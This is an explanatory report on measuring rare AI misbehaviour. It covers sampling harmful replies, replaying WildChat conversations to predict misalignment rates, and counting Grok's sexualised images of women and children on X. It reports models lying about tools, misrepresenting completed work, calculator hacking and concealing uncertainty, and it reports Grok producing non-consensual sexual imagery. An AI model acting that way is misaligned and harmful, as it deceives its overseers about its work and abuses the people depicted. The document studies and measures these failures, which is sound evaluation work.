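They found that misbehaviour is often rare rather than absent. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave only its most likely reply, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. With 10,000 attempts per request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. Small changes in wording also mattered a great deal. Rephrasing one request raised the chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%, so a rate measured on one set of prompts may be a poor guide to the rate on prompts that real users write.

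Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst risk among unseen prompts, and the forecasts were accurate. However, the prompts were 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, split at random, so almost every "unseen" prompt was a new version of a request the forecast had already used. Their method requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason before answering. Its estimates also include the grader's false positives. If the grader has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a harmful reply that occurs once in 10,000 attempts is as hard to measure with this method as it was in the log.

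Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for rare behaviour in closed models step by step. For example, they might keep the worst tenth of a set of prompts, generate variations on those, and keep the worst tenth again. Three such steps reach prompts as extreme as the worst 1 in 1,000. The method needs only the model's replies, and it can estimate the chance of extremely long output from as few as 200 of them. But the researchers generate the prompts as artificial sequences from random numbers, and they state that their results do not estimate prevalence in deployment.

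*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) says this field is at an early stage. Its method devotes more of its sampling to partly written replies that look likely to turn out badly. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) goes further and trains the model itself so that its worst behaviour is easier to forecast.

A developer would need to average elicitation probabilities over real prompts to turn them into a rate for real use. It could draw prompts from its logs with known probabilities, estimate each prompt's elicitation probability by importance sampling, and weight each estimate by one over the prompt's probability of being drawn. This could give a rate for a behaviour that nobody has yet seen in the logs, but a few unusual prompts might account for most of that rate, and the sample could easily miss them. Angell and colleagues leave estimates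 for ordinary prompts to future work. An outsider trying this would need the model's weights and a substitute for the private prompts.

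## Volunteered conversations as a stand-in for private logs: WildChat

WildChat is the best-tested public substitute for private prompts. It is a collection of conversations with two chatbots that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI hosted the chatbots on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data, and let people use them for free if they agreed to have their transcripts published. According to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), the collection holds 1,039,785 conversations from 9 April 2023 to 1 May 2024.

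WildChat is a non-probability sample because nobody knows the chance that a given chatbot conversation would be included. A person had to find the Hugging Face page, prefer it to ChatGPT's own site, and accept publication. Some had a reason to use it because it offered GPT-4 without a subscription, but the publication requirement might deter someone with a confidential contract to summarise. However, *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that some users shared sensitive information even though they had agreed to publication.

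The mix of topics also differs from what companies report. According to Willison (2024), two Washington Post journalists sorted a random sample of 458 WildChat queries and found that 21% were creative writing and roleplay, 18% were homework help and only 7% were coding. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations in Anthropic's Claude app in February 2026, according to figures collected in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The products, years and categories differ, but definitions alone are unlikely to explain a fivefold gap.

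Some of the "users" are programs. *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a study of how response times affect chatbot users, excluded WildChat traffic from any internet address with more than 50 conversations a day. In compar:IA, a French collection from a site where people compare chatbots, the same study found that 119 automated accounts had produced 14,893 of 410,016 conversations. Anyone estimating a rate from such data has to decide whether automated conversations belong to the target population.

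Sampling at random from WildChat doesn't solve the selection problem. *Invisible failures*, for example, removed immediate refusals and conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit, then drew 100,000 at random from the remaining English ones. This supports design-based inference about the filtered English conversations in WildChat. Extending the result to ChatGPT's users requires an assumption about how they compare with WildChat's users, which only someone with ChatGPT's logs can check.

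### OpenAI's test against its own logs

OpenAI made this check in June 2026 using deployment simulation, its method of replaying old conversations through a new model. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) describes an earlier public collection of a million conversations, most of them with Vicuna, an open model that the collecting website offered by default. The paper had already suggested reusing the prompts by having other models regenerate the answers, and OpenAI added the comparison with real rates.

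Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, drew about 100,000 random WildChat conversations and had five OpenAI models rewrite the final reply in each. A grader based on GPT-5 Thinking checked the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers compared the resulting rates with OpenAI's best estimates of the real ones, which came from at least about 200,000 production conversations per model. Williams and colleagues report a separate analysis of three of the five models. The two sets of figures are not interchangeable:

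| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, GPT-5 and o3 |
| Size of the errors | 2.44× on average, against 1.75× with recent production data | 95% of predictions within 1.04 orders of magnitude (11×) |
| Comparing models | Picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time | Mean rank correlation of 0.57 within categories |
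| Average error on misaligned behaviour, grader sees the reasoning | 2.5× | 3.6× |
| The same, grader does not see the reasoning | 3.1× | 4.0× |

An average error of 2.44× is surprisingly small for prompts that were two to three years old and came from a different website. Estimates that accurate can distinguish a behaviour that occurs in one reply in 300 from one that occurs in one in 30,000. But an auditor with a single forecast doesn't know whether its error is average, and about one prediction in twenty was off by more than a factor of 11. If WildChat gives a rate of 50 per 100,000, a factor of 11 either way gives a range of about 5 to 550 per 100,000.

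The comparisons between models are weaker. Picking the better of two models 63.9% of the time is a modest improvement on a coin toss, and an auditor who used WildChat to decide which of two versions shows some behaviour more often would be wrong more than a third of the time. Sheahan and Carroll's correlation of 0.65 between predicted and real rates is also weaker evidence than it seems because, as with the forecasts from OpenAI's logs, much of it could come from some behaviours always being far more common than others. More encouragingly, replaying conversations from 2023 through GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, even though the behaviour first appeared with that model and so could not have been in the original conversations.

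Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought, so both analyses repeated the grading without it. The average error rose only a little. Williams and colleagues found that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.115), but with so few categories and models this is weak evidence that leaving out the chain of thought didn't reduce accuracy. In the five-model analysis, the error roughly tripled for one category, concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a doubtful answer as certain.

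WildChat performed worst on agent-related behaviours. Sheahan and Carroll put six categories in this group, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, and report errors about 37 times larger for these than for the other categories. This figure can't be the same kind of average as the 3.6× in the table. The group contains six of the eight misalignment categories, and no multiplicative error is below 1, so an ordinary average over the eight would be at least 28. A few very large errors probably account for most of the 37× figure. Errors in the agent group were also significantly larger on a second measure that allows for sampling noise, so the direction of the difference is not in doubt.

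The likely reason is that WildChat contains little agent work. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The real rates in this test came from ChatGPT, which has far fewer agent conversations than Codex, so WildChat would probably do even worse as a substitute for a coding agent's logs.

The test also had an advantage that an outsider's study using WildChat would lack. Sheahan and Carroll ran the models with the same safety systems and sampling software for both sets of rates, while an outside researcher would call a model through its API, without ChatGPT's standing instructions or its exact tools. OpenAI's forecasts showed that such differences in environment can cause larger errors than a change in the prompts. So the test supports using WildChat's prompts, but doesn't show how accurate an outsider's complete procedure would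 be.

### Why a million conversations can be worth a thousand

WildChat's size makes it tempting to treat its rates as precise. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018) how little size helps when selection is related to the thing being measured. Suppose n of the N conversations in a population are volunteered, so that the volunteered share is f = n/N. Then

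volunteered rate − true rate = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the behaviour in the population, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a true rate p. The term ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across all N conversations between being volunteered and showing the behaviour.

The formula requires no assumptions. Let Rᵢ be 1 if conversation i is volunteered, let yᵢ be 1 if it shows the behaviour, and let each be 0 otherwise. The volunteered rate is the population average of Rᵢyᵢ divided by f. Subtracting the true rate leaves the covariance of R and y, divided by f. The covariance is the correlation of R and y times their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so dividing by f gives the formula.

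Suppose a behaviour occurs in 0.1% of a billion conversations, but in 0.2% of the million that users volunteered. The volunteered sample is then off by 0.1 percentage points. For a simple random sample of m conversations, the typical error is σ/√m, and setting this equal to 0.001 gives m = 0.000999/0.000001, or about 1,000. The million volunteered conversations therefore give an estimate no more accurate than a random thousand, which would contain one case on average, and often none or two. In this example ρ is only about 0.001, a correlation that would seem negligible in most studies.

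The usual confidence interval doesn't account for bias from who volunteers. For 2,000 cases in a million conversations, it runs from 0.191% to 0.209%, well above the true rate of 0.1%. Ten million conversations from the same kind of volunteer would narrow it to between 0.197% and 0.203% without reducing the bias. Meng's example was the 2016 American presidential election, for which he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a survey and saying that one would vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, are about as accurate as those from a random sample of 400.

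WildChat is a more extreme case because none of its conversations come from GPT-5.4's traffic in March 2026. There is therefore no volunteered share f, only a gap between the behaviour's rate on WildChat prompts and its rate on prompts from that traffic. Replaying all one million conversations instead of 100,000 would reduce the noise but not this gap.

The same arithmetic gives the size of the random sample that would be as accurate as WildChat. If a forecast is k times the true rate p, a random sample with the same typical error has about 1/((k − 1)²p) replies. With the average error of 2.44× and a behaviour that occurs in one reply in 1,000, this is about 480 real replies if the forecast is too high, and about 2,900 if it is too low. For a behaviour ten times rarer, both numbers are ten times larger. A random sample of a few hundred real replies could therefore be about as accurate as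 WildChat for common misbehaviour. For rare misbehaviour, an outsider would need thousands of real replies, and few outsiders have access to that many.

### Weighting volunteers to resemble everyone

Analysts often try to correct a volunteered sample by weighting it. Post-stratification divides the conversations into groups, such as topics, whose true shares are known from another source:

estimated prevalence = Σ Wₕ × rₕ, summed over the groups

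Wₕ is group h's share of the whole population, and rₕ is the rate among the volunteered conversations in that group. Suppose a volunteered collection has too many conversations about personal problems, and a grader looks for replies that encourage emotional dependence.

| | Personal problems | Everything else | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of volunteered conversations | 15% | 85% | 100% |
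| Share of all conversations | 5% | 95% | 100% |
| Rate among volunteered conversations | 2% | 0.1% | 0.385% |
| Contribution after weighting | 0.1% | 0.095% | 0.195% |

Weighting cuts the estimate in half. This is right if the volunteered conversations about personal problems resemble the others on that topic. But suppose people in the deepest distress avoid a chatbot that publishes transcripts, and the real rate for the topic is 6%. The true prevalence is then 0.05 × 6% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or 0.395%. The raw estimate of 0.385% was close to this because the excess of personal conversations happened to offset the absence of the most distressed users' conversations, and weighting corrects only the excess.

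Propensity weighting can use many features at once. The analyst combines the volunteered conversations with a reference sample that represents the population, then trains a classifier to predict which set each conversation came from. If the classifier gives a conversation a probability e of coming from the volunteered set, the odds e/(1 − e) are proportional to how readily people volunteer conversations of that kind. The conversation therefore gets a weight of (1 − e)/e, which is 0.25 when e = 0.8 and 4 when e = 0.2. The Hájek estimator can use these weights directly because it needs inclusion probabilities only up to a common factor.

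Both methods assume that volunteered conversations resemble others with the same recorded features, and both require every kind of conversation to have had some chance of selection. WildChat fails the second requirement for long coding sessions in which a model edits files and runs tests. Giving WildChat's programming questions five times their weight would raise coding from 7% to 35% of the total, but they would still be short questions in a chat window. A model that misreports its tests in one agent session in fifty would look honest in this sample, because users never ask it to run any. OpenAI also found the largest errors for this kind of session.

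An outsider may also struggle to find a reference sample. A panel of randomly recruited people who let researchers record their chats could provide one. A developer could also train the classifier on its own logs and publish only a weight for each WildChat conversation, which would reveal much less than the logs. Sheahan and Carroll replayed a random subset of WildChat without weighting it, so weighting might correct some of the remaining gap.

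### What company reports leave out

The companies' own reports on how people use their products are the obvious source of population shares for weighting, but they also have gaps. *AI Fiction in the Wild* points out that recent reports don't mention erotic conversations, despite plenty of other evidence that people have them. The companies may have counted them under a broader heading such as content creation. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* found that political conversations make up 3.3% to 3.9% of WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, but the company reports it examined give no comparable estimate.

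Researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions set up the AI Observatory to provide an independent account of how people use AI. Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that they combined seven existing datasets, which researchers had collected with users' consent. The combined set contains 24,521 conversations from about 5,000 people, who used 52 models between 2023 and 2025. Anka Reuel, who leads the project with Shayne Longpre, told Guo that there is no independent source to corroborate what the companies publish.

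According to MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026), the team's paper, *The AI Observatory: A Public Measure of Real-World AI Use*, found that the filter Anthropic uses to select work-related conversations would remove 48% of the Observatory's data, including a disproportionate share of personal and sensitive uses. Such a filter is reasonable in a report about work, but it changes the target population. If signs of emotional reliance appear in 0.01% of the conversations the filter keeps and 0.2% of those it removes, the overall rate is 0.52 × 0.01% + 0.48 × 0.2%, or about 0.1%. That is about ten times the rate among the conversations the filter keeps.

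The 48% is an estimate from volunteers, so the share for Claude's real traffic could be quite different. The Observatory is also too small to measure rare misbehaviour. It has about 470 conversations per model on average, and by the rule of three, finding no cases in 470 conversations would only show that the rate is below about 0.6%. It is more useful for describing common uses, including those that a company has little reason to publicise.

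### Shared links and donated transcripts

Other collections come from the "share" button, which gives a conversation a public web address. *ShareChat* (2025) gathered 142,808 such conversations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. They took place in the companies' own apps and run to October 2025, later than the original WildChat. Some include the sources the model consulted or the reasoning the app displayed, which would help a grader looking for invented evidence.

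ShareChat conversations are also longer than WildChat ones. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) paired each answer with the user's next message in English conversations from both collections, and found an average of 6.9 pairs per conversation in ShareChat and 3.3 in WildChat. In ShareChat, users questioned or disputed 30.3% of the answers that made a checkable claim, compared with 25.2% in WildChat. People may dispute answers more often in long conversations, or may prefer to share conversations in which they caught the model making a mistake. The two collections also differ in the models they cover, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

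The second explanation points to the main weakness of shared links. WildChat's users had to agree to publication before they could use the chatbot, but people who share a link have already read the answer, and may share it because it was brilliant, funny or outrageous. Selection then depends directly on the behaviour the analyst wants to count. If people share one ordinary conversation in 10,000 but one in 100 of those where the model insults them, a true insult rate of 0.01% becomes about 1% in the collection. Replaying the conversations through another model reduces this problem because the new model writes its own answers, but the messages that provoked the original insults remain over-represented.

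Donated transcripts have the same weakness. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, started with 553 transcripts donated by users of Replika and Character.AI and kept 145 after removing short conversations and roleplay unconnected to the user's real identity. The researchers acknowledge the self-selection and added a controlled study in which 110 participants talked to a chatbot weekly for four weeks. Donated transcripts are still valuable because outsiders have hardly any other way to see how people use these products. They can show that a companion chatbot responded badly to a vulnerable person, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

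Shared links can at least be more current. *sharetrawl*, a dataset updated weekly, held 244,484 shared conversations from nine platforms in September 2026. According to its description, public collections lag behind live traffic by 6 to 12 months and often remove toxic output. When toxic output has been removed, a study that counts it in the original replies will find too few cases, and one that replays the conversations may lack the prompts that lead to it. *sharetrawl* keeps toxic output, but only from conversations that people chose to share.

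### Whether the result holds for other companies' models

OpenAI has compared WildChat with real traffic only for its own models, and the result may not hold for other developers' models. WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI's older models, so their requests may resemble those of today's ChatGPT users more than those of people who use Claude for programming or Grok inside a social network. Williams and colleagues raise this possibility and ask other developers to run the same test.

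Sheahan and Carroll applied the method to other companies' models, but had no real rates to check the results against. They collected responses to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models from four companies, and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each response contained anything misaligned, without giving it a list of categories. For 11 of the models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

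The two tests agree closely, but neither ranking was checked against the other companies' logs. If newer models do better on both tests, that trend alone would produce much of the agreement. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary failures, such as invented facts or poor judgement about when to refuse, may drive both scores. They also warn that an OpenAI grader might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 reversed the order of only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the same bias. Even a correct ranking would not establish the rates, because a proxy that overstated every model's rate fivefold would still rank the models correctly.

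Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* argues that public datasets lean towards casual use and may not reflect how most people use AI. It describes a pilot in which three outside institutions designed and ran their own studies of Claude's usage data, through a tool meant to protect users' privacy. Such access could remove the need for a proxy in those studies, but it requires Anthropic's permission. Anthropic could also replay WildChat through its models and publish the ratio of predicted to real rates for each behaviour. Outsiders could then judge how far to trust the rates they get for Claude from public prompts, without seeing private conversations.

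## A public feed of model outputs: Grok's images on X

Outsiders can rarely sample a model's outputs without the developer's permission or the help of volunteers. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was an exception around New Year 2026. Anyone could publicly ask its account on X, the social network xAI owned, to make or alter an image, and the account posted the result publicly. In late December, X began letting users edit other people's pictures with one click. Users then flooded the account with requests to undress women and children, and several groups tried to count the resulting images.

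In *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. The New York Times published a lower estimate the same day, of at least 1.8 million images of women, in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris, had already released the first of these analyses, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher, counted the images from a single day for Bloomberg, whose story The Star carried as *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

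All four used the image as their unit and Grok's public account as their source, but they differed in almost everything else.

| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Conger and colleagues | Bouchaud | Oh, in The Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January (graded images: 1 to 7 January) | 25 December to 1 January | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January |
| What counts | Photorealistic person in a sexual pose or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similar; sexual fluids | Sexualised image of a woman | Person in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | "Sexually suggestive or nudifying" image |
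| Images examined | Random sample of 20,000 | 525,000 | About 20,000, "not exhaustive" | Images the account posted that day |
| Grader | AI tool; people confirmed images of children | Two AI models; people checked a selection | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite; manual check of 100 | No description |
| Share | 65% | At least 41% | 53% | 85% of Grok's images "overall" |
| Scaled to | 4.6 million images | 4.4 million, from the analytics company Tweet Binder | No total | No scaling; about 6,700 an hour |

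### From a sampled share to a total

The Center's grader flagged 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images. To turn this into a total, the researchers multiplied the share by the number of images in the population:

estimated total = N × k/n

Here k is the number of cases in a sample of n, and N is the population size. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator when every image has the same probability, n/N, of being sampled. The published results imply an N of about 4,621,000, so each sampled image represents 231 images. The 12,995 flagged images in the sample give an estimate of 3.0 million, and the 101 sexualised images of apparent children give an estimate of about 23,300.

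If the draw was random, sampling error hardly affects the larger figure. The 95% interval for the share is 65% plus or minus 0.7 percentage points, or 2.97 to 3.03 million images. The figure for children is much less certain because it comes from only 101 cases. With k cases of a rare behaviour, the margin of error is roughly 1.96/√k of the estimate, or about 20% here. Wilson's interval runs from about 19,000 to 28,000 images, so even the first two digits of the Center's estimate of 23,338 are uncertain.

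These intervals treat N as exactly known. If the true number of images were 5% lower, the estimate of 3 million would fall by 150,000, about five times its sampling margin.

Errors by the grader could matter even more. The Center reports that its AI tool had an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged images that really are cases:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

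The number of flagged images times precision and the number of real cases times recall both equal the number of real cases that the grader flagged, so the true share is the measured share × precision ÷ recall. If precision and recall are both 95%, false alarms and missed cases cancel, and 65% is correct. But a precision of 100% and a recall of 90.5% also give an F1 of 95%, and the true share would then be 72%. If precision were 90.5% and recall 100%, it would be 59%. An F1 of 95% is therefore compatible with 2.7 to 3.3 million images, a range ten times as wide as the sampling error. The extremes are unlikely, but even a precision of 93% and a recall of 97% would lower the share by nearly three points. Publishing precision and recall separately would have let readers correct the estimate.

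The count of images showing children is probably too low. People reviewed the images the AI-assisted process had flagged and kept only those of someone clearly under 18, which removed false alarms but couldn't recover images the process had missed. The researchers also tried to avoid viewing child sexual abuse material, which may have left some of the worst images out of the count. If the process found four-fifths of the cases, the true total would be about 29,000, just above the top of the sampling interval.

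### Why the shares differ

The Center's 65% and Bouchaud's 53% differ by twelve points, and almost none of that gap is due to chance. The shares in two random samples of 20,000 from the same population would usually differ by less than one point.

The estimates differ partly because The New York Times counted only women. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the images of people in minimal attire showed women, so women in minimal attire made up about 43% of all images. That is close to the newspaper's 41%, although the dates and graders differed and the newspaper meant its figure as a minimum. If women also made up 81% of the Center's cases, its figure for women alone would be 53%, still well above 41%.

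The treatment of swimwear could account for much of the remaining difference. The Center's definition counts a photorealistic picture of someone in an ordinary swimsuit as sexualised. The newspaper used one model to detect women and another to decide whether the image was sexual, and its article links to OpenAI's guide to content moderation. A content moderation model may not classify an ordinary beach photograph as sexual. Unlike Bouchaud's definition, the Center's excludes drawings and cartoons, which makes it narrower in that respect.

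The studies also cover different dates. Conger and colleagues report that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December, and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from then on. Bouchaud's period ended on 1 January, so most of it came before the surge, when a smaller group of users may have been asking for different things. Multiplying Bouchaud's 53% by the Center's 4.6 million to get 2.4 million images would therefore apply a share from one period to a total from another.

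The newspaper's calculation has a smaller version of this problem. It graded images from 1 to 7 January and applied the result to a total that also included 31 December and 8 January. If traffic was even, 22% of the images could not have been selected. If the share on those two days was ten points lower than on the others, the overall share would be about two points lower than the newspaper's estimate. The sampling error for 525,000 randomly chosen images is only 0.13 points, but the article does not explain how the newspaper chose its images, and that figure applies only if the choice was random.

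The widest gap is between the newspaper's 41% and Oh's 85%. If Oh's share describes the same 24 hours as her count, dates cannot explain this gap, because that day falls within the newspaper's week. Adding men to the newspaper's figure in the proportion Bouchaud found would raise it only to about 51%. The rest must come from differences in the definition, the grader or the set of images. Bloomberg's story doesn't give enough detail about Oh's method to separate their effects.

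Bouchaud reports that 2% of images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, but this includes children in ordinary clothes, so it isn't directly comparable to the Center's 0.5% figure for children. Manual review of that group found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample, less than a third of the Center's share. This gap is also too large to be due to chance. Both figures may still be accurate, because the Center's definition covers boys and sexual poses as well as clothing, and its period includes the surge.

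### Consent, requests and people

The Center did not analyse the prompts or the original pictures, so it could not tell which images altered a real photograph or whether the person in it had agreed. Some accounts soon left out this limitation. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written summary in an incident database, describes all 3 million images as non-consensual. In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, over Grok's images. Harrison Dupré (2026) wrote at the time of millions of nonconsensual images in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, linking to the New York Times estimate.

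Many of the images were surely non-consensual. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, and found that when someone called on Grok in a reply, somebody else had written the original post 97.5% of the time. But this figure covers every kind of request, including questions about the news, and as few as a quarter of the mentions asked for an image. Measuring consent would require a random sample of sexualised images, each linked to its prompt and source photograph. Even then, the grader would often have to guess whether the person pictured had consented, because a user can upload a picture of someone else as an original post.

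The 65% is also not the rate at which Grok complied with sexual requests, because the denominator excludes refused requests. Like Anthropic's rates for Claude, it mixes what users asked for with how the model responded. A sample of requests could separate the two, provided the researcher did not choose them for being abusive. *Grok'd*, a rapid analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience, examined 1,625 requests for abusive images, so it can describe what abusers asked for but not how common abuse was among all requests.

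Three million images could involve far fewer than three million victims, because several images can show the same person. Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from requests by about 8,500 users, and the report describes five different requests aimed at a single original post.

### Whether the list was complete

The Center describes its 20,000 images as a random sample from the 4.6 million. If it drew them from a list of every image, each had a 0.43% chance of selection and the inference is design-based. If it drew them from a partial collection and took the total from elsewhere, the estimate also depends on the missing images resembling those in the collection. Bouchaud's collection, which was not exhaustive, is a non-probability sample.

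The two published totals agree well. Adding two days at the earlier average of 35,000 images a day to the newspaper's 4.4 million gives nearly 4.5 million, compared with the Center's 4.6 million for the same 11 days. The newspaper's figure is a rounded minimum, and traffic may already have been rising on 29 December, so the small difference is not a concern. The agreement is weaker evidence if both totals depend on the same data. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, many analytics services are said to be reliable because they use X's API. All of these services would miss any posts that the API omits.

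Oh's count does not fit the totals as well. If 6,700 images an hour were 85% of Grok's output, the account was posting about 7,900 images an hour, but the newspaper's total works out at over 20,000. An unusually quiet day is unlikely in the middle of the surge, so her collection probably missed many images, or the 85% came from a different set. Her hourly figure is best read as a minimum. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, counted even fewer. It found about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it observed on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. The Center's average was 190 sexualised images a minute. The definitions and dates differ, but a count per minute also falls when the observer sees less of the stream, while the share of images that are sexualised need not.

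A sample can also miss deleted posts. Bouchaud collected posts on 2 January and could not include any that had disappeared since 25 December, though the report found most of the content still online. A later collection could have missed more. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that only 29 of the Center's 101 images of children were still in public posts on 15 January. If X had removed few other images, someone sampling the visible posts that day would have estimated fewer than 7,000 sexualised images of children instead of 23,000. Engadget reports that images from deleted posts remained available at their direct addresses, so a researcher who had saved the links could still grade them. A service that records posts as they appear avoids most of this error.

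The groups could check how complete their collections are by comparing them. By mid-January AI Forensics had gathered about 90,000 Grok images, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed*. If the Center's list of 4.6 million images included nearly all of the AI Forensics images from the same 11 days, the list would be close to complete, unless both groups had missed the same posts. X could settle the question by publishing the number of images that Grok posted each day, but it has not welcomed outside research. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked work by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch on AI-generated sexual images. Musk also sued the Center in 2023 over an earlier collection of data from X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending when the Grok estimates appeared.

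### The fall in mid-January

On 9 January, X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying users. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), verified accounts, which pay for a subscription, made 22% of the images before this change and virtually all of them afterwards. The number of sexualised images fell sharply. WIRED's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs and Saris* reports that Oh counted over 7,700 an hour on 7 January, and later more than 1,500 "harmful" images an hour. If paying users had carried on as before and everyone else had stopped, the count would have been 22% of 7,700, or about 1,700. The restriction seems to have reduced the number of people who could make such images without changing what Grok would produce for those who remained.

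AI Forensics' update found people in minimal attire in fewer than 10% of images on 13 and 14 January, down from about half at New Year. A drop that large would be too big to attribute to chance, even in a sample of a few hundred images. The loss of free users could explain it only if paying users had rarely made such images. In that case, about 65% of free users' images would have had to show minimal attire to produce the original average, and Oh's later count would have been much lower. AI Forensics could check this by comparing verified users' images before and after the change.

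A change in Grok is the better explanation. X announced late on 14 January that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, so it had probably begun blocking these edits earlier. Bouchaud told WIRED that X appeared to have "pulled the plug" on the function.

The size of the improvement still depends on the definition. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but continued to produce images of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The Center's definition counts a one-piece as swimwear, but a grader looking for AI Forensics' "minimal attire" might not count it. If users switched from bikinis to one-pieces, AI Forensics' share could fall further than the Center's.

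### Images outside the feed

None of these estimates covers Grok's separate app and website, or the private chat with Grok inside X. Images from the app and website are private by default. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the app still made images for free after X began charging for them, which gave people a reason to switch to the app.

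Suppose the account had been posting 270,000 sexualised images a day, roughly the Center's average, and the restrictions cut this to 10,000. If the users who lost access gave up, Grok would make 260,000 fewer such images a day. If they all took their requests to the app, Grok would make just as many, but outsiders could no longer see most of them. The public feed would look the same in both cases, so a fall on X is evidence about the effect of the restrictions on X, but not about how many sexualised images Grok makes overall.

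The evidence from the app shows that the behaviour continued there, but can't be used to estimate its rate. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok on 19 January and found nudity or sexual activity in the overwhelming majority. Outsiders can normally see such conversations only if somebody has shared a link, so the collection probably has the same weakness as other shared chats. WIRED's *Grok Is Generating Sexual Content Far More Graphic Than What's on X* was based on about 1,200 links, some of which appeared on a forum for pornographic deepfakes, where the people posting are hardly typical of the app's users.

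Later findings have the same limit. In June, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform. *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that in September the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content. To estimate how often the safeguards fail across all of Grok's products, xAI, or someone it gives access to, would have to sample logs from the app and website as well as the public posts.

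## Random samples from guessed identifiers: YouTube and TikTok

Nobody outside X had a verified list of all Grok's images, and most platforms publish no list of what they hold. But every public item has an address, which usually contains an identifier in a fixed format. Anyone who knows the format can work out which identifiers are possible and use them as a sampling frame. A researcher guesses identifiers at random and keeps those that lead to something. If M identifiers are possible and a share h of the guesses succeed, then

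estimated number of items = M × h

The successful guesses are also a random sample of the items, so a grader can estimate prevalence from them.

*How big is YouTube?* (Zuckerman, 2023) uses an example from Facebook to explain why the total number of views matters. The campaign group Avaaz counted 3.8 billion views of COVID misinformation on Facebook in a year. Facebook has about 3 billion users, and if each sees thirty posts a day, misinformation made up about one in 8,600 of all views that year.

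### Guessing YouTube addresses

YouTube identifies each video by 11 characters. The first ten can each take 64 values and the last can take 16, which gives 64¹⁰ × 16 = 2⁶⁴, or about 18.4 quintillion, possible identifiers. If there are ten billion videos, about one random guess in 1.8 billion matches a video. At a thousand guesses a second, finding one video would take about three weeks, and finding 10,000 would take nearly 600 years.

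Zhou, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Counting YouTube Videos via Random Prefix Sampling*, found a shortcut by accident. When they searched YouTube for "watch?v=" followed by four characters, it returned videos whose identifiers began with those characters and then had a hyphen. The search ignored capitalisation, so four letters covered 2⁴ = 16 possible beginnings at once. Such a query covers 16/64⁵ of all identifiers, or about one in 67 million. The total follows from

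estimated number of videos = average number found per query ÷ share of identifiers covered by one query

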